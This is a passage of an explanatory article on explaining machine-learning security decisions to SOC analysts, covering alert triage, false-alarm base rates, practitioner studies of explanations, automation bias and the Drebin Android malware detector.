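# Explaining AI security decisions to human operators, and whether explainability should limit the choice of AI methods

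## What AI decides in security operations, and what counts as an explanation

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. SOCs now do much of their work with machine learning, software that derives its rules from past data. This software scores files, ranks alerts, discards some of them, and in some organisations cuts a machine off from the network before anyone has checked. People still have to approve these decisions, check them or answer for them later, often without being able to see how the software reached them. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show them how.

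Explaining AI decisions in security raises two questions. The first is what explanations people in a security operations center (SOC) need, and whether current methods can give them explanations that are both true and useful. The second is whether a SOC should refuse a system whose decisions nobody can explain, even if that system catches more attacks.

### How an alert travels

A SOC sorts through events, nearly all of them harmless, to find the few that belong to incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards body NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. It defines an incident more narrowly, as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful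 authority, or that violates law or security policy.

Suppose a payroll clerk opens an email attachment one evening. The word processor starts a command-line tool, which downloads a file from a web address that nobody in the company has contacted before. Monitoring software on the laptop (endpoint detection and response, or EDR) logs the programs that ran, network sensors log the connection, and a central system (security information and event management, or SIEM) collects and correlates the records. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports that SIEMs at some big companies take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

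Detectors check these records. Some are rules that people wrote, such as "a word processor has started a command-line tool", and others are learned models that output a score. A detector raises an alert when its rule matches or its score crosses a threshold. Other software then filters out alerts that look harmless, ranks the rest, and groups those that seem related, so that a person sees the clerk's attachment, the tool and the download as one incident.

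That person is usually a junior, or tier 1, analyst, who triages alerts by deciding whether each one is a real threat and whether to pursue it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of about fourteen months inside a large university's SOC, describes the steps. The analyst reviews the alert, gathers evidence from security tools and logs, determines whether the activity is benign or needs escalation, and documents the result in a ticket. Most of the analysts there were students working 10 to 20 hours a week, and they needed to know the university's systems and users as well as the formal procedures. For the payroll laptop, an analyst might ask whether the clerk expected the attachment and whether the same sequence has appeared on other machines.

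If the alert passes triage, tier 2 analysts investigate it. Tier 3 analysts carry out forensic work and search for intruders that no alert has detected. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, adds a fourth tier for the manager who coordinates all of this work. Once the team declares an incident, responders try to limit the damage, find the cause and restore normal operation. They often follow a playbook, a written list of steps for one type of situation. In this case, they might isolate the laptop, block the web address and reset the clerk's password.

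Several people therefore have a stake in the software's decision, and they want different things from it. The analyst has a queue to get through. The incident responder needs to know which systems the attacker has touched before disconnecting anything. The model maintainer trains, monitors and corrects the detection model, wants to know why it errs, and may well work for the vendor rather than the SOC. The manager answers for the outcome to the organisation's leadership. Nelson and colleagues point out that these leaders may themselves hold the authority over drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. The affected user is the clerk, whose laptop has just stopped working and who may have done nothing wrong.

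*SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in security, includes attackers among those who use explanations, because knowing what triggers a detector also helps them avoid it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events a day, and 10 of them belong to attacks. Suppose also that it raises an alert on 1% of the harmless events. This 1% is its false-alarm rate. There are 9,990 harmless events, and 1% of 9,990 is 99.9, so the SOC gets about 100 false alarms a day. If the detector also catches all 10 attacks, which is generous, the analysts face about 110 alerts, of which 10 are real. In the notation of probability:

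P(attack | alert) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

So an alert has about a 9% chance of being an attack, although the detector classifies 99% of all events correctly. Judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. In this example, catching all 10 attacks instead of 8 raises the share of alerts that are real from 7.4% to only about 9%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% then raises that share to about 17%. For half of all alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

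If anything, the invented numbers overstate the share of alerts that are true attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, measured the network alerts of a working SOC, and Ndichu and colleagues report that it linked roughly 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. That is about one alert in 10,000, compared with one in eleven in the invented example. The figure comes from one SOC, and the other 99.99% are not all false alarms in the sense used here, since the study counts attack attempts separately from true attacks.

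Such figures are commonly confused in two ways. First, their denominators can differ. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which up to 99% of SOC alerts are false positives. That is a share of alerts, whereas the 1% above is a share of harmless events, so a vendor's "1%" and an analyst's "91%" can describe the same detector. Second, a "false" alarm can be technically correct. A scanner may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine that the organisation has decided to leave alone because an old application depends on it. Practitioners call this a benign trigger. It counts as a false alarm here because no attack took place, but the detector worked as designed and information about the organisation was missing.

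An analyst can therefore sensibly start by assuming that any alert is false. An explanation has to help the analyst dismiss the hundred false alerts and catch the ten real ones, without making the real ones easier to dismiss.

### What the software decides

Decisions made by software in a SOC vary in how much they matter. The least consequential is to score something and leave the rest to people. In *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) describe such a system in a security product made by their employer, Microsoft. It ranks open incidents by urgency but does not determine whether they are attacks. With a bad score, an analyst loses time by reaching the wrong incident first. Queues do not always empty, so a low score can also amount to dismissing an incident. The paper cites earlier work in which large organisations saw up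 to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them.

A filter dismisses some alerts outright. It sorts each alert into "pass" or "suppress", and no analyst sees the suppressed ones. When it wrongly suppresses an alert about the payroll laptop, nobody asks why, because nobody knows the filter made a decision. Only someone who samples the suppressed alerts, most likely the model maintainer, will find the mistake.

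Other systems recommend an action, such as "isolate this laptop", and wait for approval. The person is then the last check, and the danger is over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it. A persuasive explanation for a wrong recommendation could make over-reliance worse.

The most consequential decisions are automated responses, which the system carries out without prior human approval. Mohsin and colleagues list blocking addresses, isolating machines and revoking access among the actions that current tools can take with minimal human input. Often the action follows a fixed playbook, which the learned model's score triggers. By the base-rate calculation, if the detector above isolated a different machine on every alert, it would cut off about 100 harmless machines a day. Any explanation comes after the action,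 when a responder has to decide whether to undo it and the clerk wants to know what happened.

Mohsin and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and propose choosing the level by the task's complexity and risk. The ordering by consequence is only rough, because suppressing the one alert that would have revealed a ransomware attack does far more harm than blocking a harmless address for an hour.

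### Four things people mean by an explanation

If the detector gives the payroll laptop a score of 0.93 out of 1 and the analyst asks why, at least four different answers would count as an explanation.

One is an account of which inputs the model used and how they produced 0.93. Model maintainers usually want this because they can repair a fault in the calculation.

An analyst may instead mean the evidence for the verdict, which here is the log entry for the command-line tool, the web address and the downloaded file. These are facts about the laptop, so they would be equally strong or weak signs of an attack without the model, and the analyst can check them in other tools.

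Another type of explanation, the counterfactual, gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the score would have stayed under the alert threshold if the company had contacted the address before. If the address belongs to a new payroll supplier, that may be all the analyst needs to close the ticket. This type of explanation would also be the most useful to an attacker, because it shows how to avoid an alert.

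Finally, the analyst may want to know how far to trust the score. That depends on how often alerts with this score have turned out to be attacks, and on whether this laptop resembles the machines the model was trained on. Among alerts like those in the calculation above, the true chance of an attack could be nearer 9%, even though a score of 0.93 looks like a 93% chance.

These answers can differ. Perhaps the model reached 0.93 mainly because the download happened in the evening. An accurate account of the calculation would then list the hour first, while a competent summary of the evidence would list the download first and might leave out the hour. Neither would be wrong, but an analyst who mistook the summary for the calculation would misunderstand the model and be surprised when it flagged someone else who worked late.

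Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, that explanations should persuade people only by helping them understand how the system works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. They also distinguish local explanations, which concern a single decision, from global ones, which concern the model's general behaviour. An analyst working on a ticket mostly needs local explanations, while a manager deciding whether to buy the detector needs global ones.

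### Models that people can read, and accounts computed afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up a few terms. The Microsoft ranking system, for example, scores each incident by adding up points for components such as severity, the attack technique involved, or the presence of a critical machine. A component earns more points the more often it occurs in the incident, though each repeat adds less, and the rarer it is across many customers' incidents. Microsoft's security researchers can scale a component's rarity by a factor between 0.1 and 2.

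A model is opaque when its calculation is too large or too abstract for a person to follow, even with full access to it. A neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and outputs a malware score is opaque because nobody could trace a program's score through the network's millions of numerical weights.

Researchers often use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" for this distinction. Nadeem and colleagues class linear models and decision trees as white-box, and neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) as black-box. They note that some studies replace the names of the input features with integers, which makes even a readable model unreadable. Secrecy can also make a model harder to understand, though to a lesser degree. Microsoft publishes the form of its ranking score but not the table of adjustment factors, so a customer can see how many points a component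 earned but not why it has the weight it does.

For opaque models, researchers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model produces its output. For example, a program can re-run the malware network on altered copies of a file and report which alterations lowered the score. The most common form is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for the output. For the payroll laptop, it might assign 0.5 of the score to the unfamiliar address, 0.3 to the command-line tool and the rest to the hour. Two widely used attribution methods are SHAP, which divides the credit by a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input.

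A separate method produces the explanation, so the explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. If an explanation attributes the output to the unfamiliar web address when it depended on the hour, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it seems sensible to the analyst.

An additive score mostly avoids this problem. The priority factors that the Microsoft product displays are the largest terms of the sum, so Freitas and colleagues can fairly call them faithful to the ranking. The analyst still sees only the top few terms, however. The displayed score also stops at 100 while the ranking uses the uncapped sum, so two incidents that both show 100 may have different places in the queue, and the analyst cannot see why from the displayed scores.

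A faithful explanation can also be a poor guide to whether an attack is under way. Freitas and colleagues warn that a rare technique is not necessarily urgent, because detection rules that customers or other vendors write may attach a rare technique label to broad, noisy alerts. Microsoft's researchers use their adjustment factors mainly to reduce such components of the score. If they miss one, the analyst sees "rare attack technique" at the top of the list, which accurately explains the score but is weak evidence of an attack.

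## What analysts ask of an explanation, and how well they explain their own decisions

Three groups of researchers have asked people in security operations what they would rather see than a label such as "rare attack technique". The people asked mostly wanted information about the event, the organisation it happened in and what to do next. These are preferences, though, and the studies include almost no measurements of whether an explanation improved a decision.

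### What practitioners say they want

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts. The rest were engineers, developers, researchers and one penetration tester. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

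| Kind of explanation | Example for a suspicious file | Expected it to help (of 18) | Had already met it in a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacts a server that attackers are known to use | 15 | 3 |
| Prediction confidence | The model is 90% confident that the file is malicious | 14 | 7 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known malware files | 16 | 3 |
| Highlighted history | The same file appeared in earlier attacks | 16 | 4 |

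Two participants thought that none of the four would meet their needs. Among the others, ten wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was right, and nine so they could understand the security event. Nobody said that prediction confidence would help them understand an event. One manager would use it to set a policy, such as investigating by hand anything below 70%, and liked that business people could follow it. A researcher thought that 72% would make security people nervous, because they want to be either right or wrong. A fixed threshold is also subject to the base-rate problem.

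Similar examples appealed to participants for a different reason. If the model flags a connection today but passed an identical one two weeks ago, either the model has changed or the earlier connection was an attack that nobody noticed. One engineer said he would investigate both possibilities. But participants wanted only examples from recent months and from their own organisation. A developer had found that the nearest matches from everywhere confused people.

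People wanted explanations for different purposes, depending on their job. Developers would use them to check that a model had learned the intended features, analysts to decide whether to follow up an alert, and vendors to convince customers. Mink and colleagues also found that handwritten rules are not always easier to understand than learned models. One manager described staff who could not interpret an alert and had to find the person who wrote the rule, even though rules are readable in principle.

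For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) spent three months surveying 248 people online, all with at least a year of SOC experience, and interviewing 24 analysts on four continents. The survey included screenshots of two dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. The paper gives no breakdown of the survey answers, so its findings about differences between tiers rest on the interviews, which covered nine analysts from tier 1, eleven from tier 2 and only four from tier 3.

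Tier 1 analysts preferred a short summary, a recommended action and any matching indicators of compromise, which are traces of known attacks such as a malicious domain. Tier 2 analysts wanted an account that connected alerts across systems and stages of an attack. Tier 3 analysts wanted to see the model's internals, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time. For the payroll laptop, a Tier 1 analyst might want "The word processor started a command-line tool, which contacted an unfamiliar address. Isolate the laptop." A Tier 2 analyst would want the sequence of events from attachment to download, and any other machines where the same sequence appeared.

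Several of these analysts said they would skip feature scores and uncertainty figures during triage, although some would return to them in a longer investigation. Experienced analysts found basic attack descriptions and step-by-step guidance less useful, and thought these would suit newcomers. Rastogi and colleagues therefore propose CORTEX, a layered display that starts with the essentials and adds detail according to the analyst's tier, the urgency of the alert and what the analyst has opened before.

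Few of the people in either study judged the output of a real explanation method on a real model. In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov showed such output to ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. The participants looked at alerts about a port scan, in which one machine probes another for ways in. One alert came from a handwritten rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with the top three features from LIME, and with the top three from SHAP.

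SHAP gave the largest share of the credit, 0.18, to a protocol value described as "No next header for IPv6". It gave 0.14 to a time-to-live value of 254, which limits how many network hops a packet may make, and 0.09 to a window size of zero. The handwritten rule describes what a scanner does, whereas the analyst has to work out what the traffic properties in the SHAP list have to do with scanning.

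Participants found the rule's alert detailed and easy to understand but rigid, which is unsurprising because most were used to such alerts. They thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge and gave too little explanation and control for making an actual decision. Still, one participant said that SHAP and LIME pointed out values he or she would never have thought to check. Many also wanted more information about the model as a whole than SHAP and LIME could provide. Eriksson and Grov had expected the opposite and planned to hide such details from analysts.

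This seems to conflict with the American-led study, whose analysts wanted the model's internals kept out of triage. Part of the difference may come from the setting, since the Norwegian participants discussed a single alert with no others waiting. But "more about the model" can also mean information other than its internals, such as its track record. When Eriksson and Grov asked what makes a good alert, participants wanted to know how precise the rule or model had been in the past and who had built it.

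All three studies found that analysts need context. Analysts want to know what a machine is for, who uses it, what normally happens on it, where the sensor sits and how colleagues dealt with similar alerts. Feature attribution cannot supply most of this. For example, if the model was never given a list of suppliers, attribution cannot show that an unfamiliar address belongs to a new payroll supplier. That fact has to come from another system, and it would be just as useful beside an alert from a handwritten rule.

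People also want explanations to recommend what to do next. One manager in Mink's study wanted to see which addresses and ports to block, but warned that a wrong specific instruction is riskier than a wrong general explanation. Another doubted that such advice would add much, because his SOC already had playbooks that its leadership reviewed regularly, and a tool's suggestions might contradict them.

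### From preference to benefit

The numbers in these studies reflect participants' opinions and are not evidence that explanations work. Fifteen of Mink's 18 participants expected highlighted features to help, but only three had seen them in a tool. Eriksson and Grov did not time their Norwegian participants. One participant thought that SHAP and LIME would speed up the work, but the group as a whole saw no advantage in analysis time for either type of alert.

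Rastogi and colleagues propose that trust rises with the amount of explanation up to a peak, then falls as detail becomes a burden. They coded interview statements for the complexity of the explanation and the trust expressed, then averaged the scores, but did not observe trust itself. The paper prints 20 of these statements, with trust scores out of ten. The average score in this sample is 4.75 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, so the printed data show no fall. The fall may still exist, because the sample is incomplete and interviewees did complain about excessive detail. Some of the coding is also puzzling, as several "high complexity" statements praise a simple box of immediate actions.

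Even a well-measured trust curve would not show where decisions are best, since an analyst can also trust a wrong verdict.

The same paper reports that analysts triaged ten alerts in a simulated SOC, and that the average time fell by about 20%, from 4.1 minutes with basic explanations to 3.3 minutes with CORTEX. The paper does not state how many analysts took part, how the researchers assigned them or how many verdicts were right, so it does not show whether the faster triage was as accurate.

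Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations were relevant and came with evidence. If true, this would matter a great deal for the choice between an interpretable model and a more accurate opaque one. One analyst they quote reasoned that extra information with an accuracy of 60% would still save time in about 60% of cases. But this ignores the time lost in the other 40%. If correct information saves three minutes and wrong information wastes ten, the analyst loses 2.2 minutes per alert on average (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10), not counting any missed attacks. Mink's participants were much less tolerant of errors, and one manager said that customers who found a tool's false positives annoying would throw it out immediately. Neither study had participants choose between an accurate tool and an explained one.

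Researchers have to watch people decide with and without an explanation to measure its benefit, as Sandia National Laboratories in the United States did in a logged trial with incident responders. Knowing how well analysts explain alarms without AI also helps.

### Twelve analysts and six alarms

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. They took six cases from the SOC's records, with 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events in total, and used cases several weeks old so that the analysts would not remember them. The analysts worked alone with their usual tools and access rights, including the SIEM and a database that lists what each machine is for. They had no AI assistance, as this SOC did not use AI in its operations.

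Each analyst had 30 minutes, about five per case, to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain the decision in their own words. Three reviewers then graded the explanations. They generally accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood why the alarm was true or false, or if another analyst could use it. They did not accept statements like "This is suspicious" or "everything is normal", and they never accepted an explanation for a wrong verdict.

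The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 instances (83%). They explained 57 of those decisions, and the reviewers accepted 22 of the explanations, which is the 39% reported in the paper's abstract. The accepted explanations cover 37% of all correct decisions and 31% of all decisions. The paper's results by case show 23 accepted explanations instead of 22, which barely changes these percentages.

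| Case | What lay behind the alarm | Correct decisions (of 12) | Accepted explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developer traffic that a firewall rule explicitly allowed | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | A blocked connection to an attacker's control server | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | A Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Repeated transmissions on an unstable wireless network | 9 | 3 |
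| 6 | A malicious script that security software had quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The analysts' 83% is less impressive than it looks, because the paper classes four of the six alarms as false, and an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. But the analysts recognised the two real attacks in 19 of 24 attempts, so they were not simply dismissing every alarm.

In Case 1, an internal machine contacted many others in a way that looked like an attacker searching the network. It was a server running Nessus, a program that checks an organisation's machines for known weaknesses, and looking it up in the asset database was enough to show that the alarm was false. All 12 analysts called the alarm false, and eight could explain why.

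Case 2 was also a false alarm, and 11 analysts recognised it, but the reviewers accepted only one explanation, "developer test". The traffic came from the developers' part of the network, and a rule specifically permitted it. Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to the operating system, which was not strictly wrong as a description of the traffic. But in this SOC such downloads deserve scrutiny because they can hide malicious activity, so that explanation was a reason to keep investigating. The analyst closed this alarm correctly, but the same reasoning could let a real attack through in another case.

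The analysts had similar trouble with Case 6, which was a real attack. Security software had quarantined a script for PowerShell, a Windows tool for automating tasks. Ten analysts classified it correctly, but some justified this by saying that the software had recognised the file as malicious, which would be true of any alarm from that software. One accepted explanation was that the script had come from the Edge web browser, a detail a colleague could check. An AI system that justifies an alert by restating its own verdict would fail by the same standard.

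Moosmann and colleagues infer that intuition, experience and rules of thumb guided the verdicts, and some participants confirmed that a case had simply felt normal. The researchers also concede that some analysts may have known the cause and expressed it badly. The grades cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the reviewers compared each text only with the cause of the alarm. They graded the evidence for the verdict but could not grade faithfulness, as the term is used for software, because nobody could observe the analyst's actual reasoning.

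More experienced participants did not reliably give better explanations. More than 70% of the participants had worked in IT for at least ten years, although none had been a SOC analyst for more than three. One person with over ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. Confidence did not reliably indicate better explanations either. One participant with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good explanations. One of the three weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence, but had not looked at details such as addresses and domains.

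The paper identifies three top performers, who came from IT support, networking and software development. All three compared several log fields, checked them against the asset database and looked for related events. Even so, two of them gave accepted explanations for only two of the six cases. These are observations about individuals in a study of 12 people, and a larger study could still find that experience helps.

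Participants often complained of missing information. Nearly everything they asked for, such as the role of a machine or the owner of an address, was in the logs or the asset database, but they had not found it in the time available. These requests match what people asked for in the interviews. A tool that puts "this is the vulnerability scanner" beside the alarm may therefore help triage more than one that explains how a model weighed the packets. Moosmann and colleagues recommend adding such facts to alerts automatically, but they did not test whether it would help.

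The study has limits that affect its headline figures. The researchers picked the six cases by hand for variety, so the 83% and 39% figures are not estimates for the SOC's daily work. Most participants said 30 minutes was too short. Participants had no incentive to do well and had to work alone, although 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure.

The grading also involved judgement. The three reviewers initially agreed on 82% of their codes, and the one with access to the SOC's internal context made the final decision. A reviewer without that access at first rejected "developer test" as too vague. Outsiders may get little from an explanation that satisfies a colleague, which is awkward for a SOC that has to justify its decisions to customers.

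The paper's overview lists Case 4 as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm, because the machine that made the Windows connectivity check should never have done so. If the footnote is right and the reviewers marked "false alarm" as correct, the share of correct decisions falls from 83% to 75%.

The comparison between cases is also weaker than the paper suggests. It argues that chance can hardly account for the differences in correct decisions, but its own test gives a probability of about 8% for a gap like the one between Cases 1 and 3 if both were equally hard, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The gap in explanations between Cases 1 and 2, eight against one, is harder to attribute to chance.

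Moosmann and colleagues studied one SOC, which is not enough to establish how well analysts in general explain themselves. Their result is still the best available human baseline, because they searched 257 documents for earlier work and found only one study of the question, with four analysts. Software that had to give a correct reason for every verdict would be held to a higher standard than the analysts at this SOC met. The reasons still matter, because in the developer case the verdict was right but the reason would have misled the next person to read the ticket.

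### When analysts accept too much

An analyst who cannot name the cause of an alarm has little basis for challenging a fluent but wrong explanation. Over-reliance is therefore a practical danger in a SOC, although Moosmann's study could not measure it because it excluded AI.

Automation bias is the general tendency to rely too much on automated tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its review of earlier research on people, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving the isolation of the payroll laptop when the purchasing records show that the address belongs to a new supplier. In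 an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as can happen when the tool suppresses alerts.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a tool that deserves attention, often because of false alarms. If ten out of eleven alerts are false, an analyst may stop reading the explanations long before one describes a real attack.

Explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they made it worse, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. For the payroll laptop, an analyst can easily check "nobody in the company has contacted this address before" by searching the logs. If the explanation is instead "A time-to-live value of 254 contributed 0.14", the analyst can confirm the value in seconds and still not know whether there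 is an attack. If the research carries over to SOCs, explanations that point to checkable evidence should reduce over-reliance more than lists of feature weights do.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. But if recording a verdict first took 30 seconds per alert, the 110 alerts a day in the earlier example would add 55 minutes to the SOC's daily work. A SOC could reserve the practice for actions that are hard to reverse.

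Most of this evidence comes from outside security. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few studies have examined how the presentation of confidence and similar signals affects whether analysts escalate. Over-reliance is also hard to measure, because a person who accepts everything from a good tool will usually be right.

The design of *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) deals with part of this difficulty. The trial randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst a queue of 25 emails to triage, drawn from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of the 93 to be malicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order. A second group of 59 saw them ordered by an AI agent's verdicts but did not know that AI was involved. The third group, of 56, saw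 them ordered the same way, along with the agent's verdicts, brief reasons for them and information about the agent's accuracy.

Comparing the second and third groups separates the effect of seeing the AI's views from the effect of a better-sorted queue. It cannot isolate the effect of the AI's reasons, because the third group received them together with the verdicts and the accuracy information. Participants in the trial also reviewed emails that the agent had judged harmless. In normal use, the product closes those emails itself, so analysts would have no chance to catch a mistake.

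Over-reliance shows only in the cases where the AI is wrong, and a good AI produces few of them. If an agent were right 95% of the time, a queue of 25 emails would contain an average of 1.25 mistakes, and 56 people each reviewing such a queue would have about 70 chances in total to accept or reject a wrong verdict. Their overall accuracy or agreement with the agent would reveal little about how they handled those 70. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a comparison of explanation styles in AI assistants, logged how often participants reversed their first judgement after reading an explanation. This measure has a similar weakness, because a reversal is a sign of over-reliance only if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

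### What an operator must be able to answer

The interviews and the field study suggest judging an explanation by whether it helps someone answer the questions specific to the decision at hand. For decisions that end up in reports to management or in court, senior analysts in Rastogi's study also wanted a record of which model produced the explanation, when, and with which configuration.

| Decision by the software | Who asks, and when | Questions the operator must be able to answer |
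|---|---|---|
| Score | The analyst, when choosing what to open | Which facts raised or lowered the score, and where can I check them? How often have alerts with this score been attacks? What does the software not know about this machine or its user? |
| Suppression | The model maintainer, when sampling discarded alerts | What kinds of alert is the filter discarding, and on what grounds? How many real attacks does the sample contain? What change would have let this alert through? |
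| Recommendation | The analyst or incident responder, before approving | What evidence supports the action, and what speaks against it? What would I have decided without the tool? What will the action interrupt, and can we reverse it? |
| Automated response | The incident responder, the manager and the affected user, afterwards | What did the system do, when, and to which machine or account? Which evidence and which model or rule triggered the action? Was there an attack? Who can undo the action, and how quickly? |

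## Drebin, a malware detector whose reasons can be read directly

Some detectors use a calculation simple enough that part of it can serve as the explanation. Drebin, which detects Android malware, is the best-known example in security. It adds up points for what it finds in an app and reports the items that contributed most to the total. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014, *Drebin*) designed it to run on a phone and give the phone's owner reasons for its decisions. Researchers still compare new detectors with it.

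### From an app to a score

Drebin collects its features without running the app. Every Android app has a manifest, a file that declares what the app needs from the phone. Drebin takes four sets of text strings from the manifest: requested hardware, requested permissions, the names of the app's components, and the system messages the app listens for, such as the notice that the phone has restarted. It takes four more sets from the app's code: calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions those calls use, calls that are common in malware, and network addresses.

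In the original data, these sets held about 545,000 different strings. Drebin represents each app as a binary vector with one entry per string, which is 1 if the string occurs in the app and 0 if it doesn't. Nearly all the entries are 0.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) then learns a weight for each string. It treats the training apps as points in a space and looks for the flat boundary that separates malicious from harmless apps with the widest margin. Broadly, strings typical of malware get positive weights and strings typical of harmless apps get negative ones. The score of an app x is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

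f(x) = Σ w(s), over every string s in x

Drebin flags the app if f(x) exceeds a threshold t. To explain the result, it picks the few largest weights that pushed the score towards "malicious" and puts each into a ready-made sentence.

Suppose a torch app contains six of the strings and the threshold is 1.0. The weights here are invented.

| Feature of the torch app | Weight |
|---|---|
| Requests permission to send text messages | +0.8 |
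| Calls the function that sends a text message | +0.6 |
| Contains the address updates.example.net | +0.5 |
| Starts when the phone has restarted | +0.3 |
| Uses the camera hardware | −0.2 |
| Contains the address play.google.com | −0.4 |
| **Score** | **1.6** |

The score is above 1.0, so Drebin flags the app. If it reports the top three features, the analyst reads something like: "App requests permission to send SMS messages. App calls function sendTextMessage to access SMS. Communication with host updates.example.net." A torch app has no obvious need to send text messages, so the analyst can check why this one has code to do so.

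Anyone who can see the weights can also work out how the result would change if the app lacked a particular feature. Without the permission, the score would be 0.8 and the app would pass. Without the unfamiliar address, the score would be 1.1 and Drebin would still flag the app.

This explanation is faithful but incomplete, like the priority factors in Microsoft's ranking. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) points out that the relevance values Drebin reports are exactly its feature weights. However, the explanation leaves out the two features that counted in the app's favour.

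The real weights are often harder to interpret than the invented ones. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that secretly sends expensive text messages, the top features were a call named sendSMS (1.12), the permission to send messages (0.84) and the telephony hardware (0.57). The last two are hardly separate evidence, since Android adds the hardware entry automatically when an app requests the permission. For another family, DroidKungFu, the largest weight (2.02) belonged to a system message called SIG_STR. To interpret that weight, an analyst would already have to know that the malware uses the message as a trigger to start working in the background.

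### What the 2014 tests measured

Arp and colleagues evaluated Drebin using 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, collected between August 2010 and October 2012. They trained it on a random two-thirds of the apps and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times. Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Nine of ten commercial virus scanners detected less, but the scanners' false-alarm rates were lower, between 0% and 0.3%.

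The researchers considered a 1% false-alarm rate acceptable because an average American phone had about 40 apps, so there would be less than one false alarm per phone. The same rate is a heavier burden for anyone checking a whole app store. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection*, cite a count of about 40,000 new apps a month on Google Play, which would mean about 400 false alarms a month.

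Most of the harmless apps that Drebin flagged also sent text messages and read sensitive data. Drebin's score is a sum, so it cannot easily avoid this error, because the permission to send messages adds the same points in a messaging app as in a torch app. Arp and colleagues would have preferred rules that combine features but considered them too hard to learn from real data. They suggested instead that the explanation would help users judge whether an app needs the suspicious function. That is plausible for the torch app, but none of their three experiments involved users. They compared the top features of four malware families with what was known about those families, which shows that the weights made sense to experts. Such gaps are common, as only 14% of the research on assisting users that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed included a user study.

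### Ageing, artefacts and evasion

A random split lets a detector train on apps from the same months as the test apps. In use, it has to judge apps written after it was trained. *TESSERACT* (2024) reports Drebin's results under both conditions as an F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of malware caught and runs from 0 to 1. Drebin scored 0.85 when the test mixed apps of all dates, but averaged 0.50 over the 48 months after its training data ended. A neural network on the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.49.

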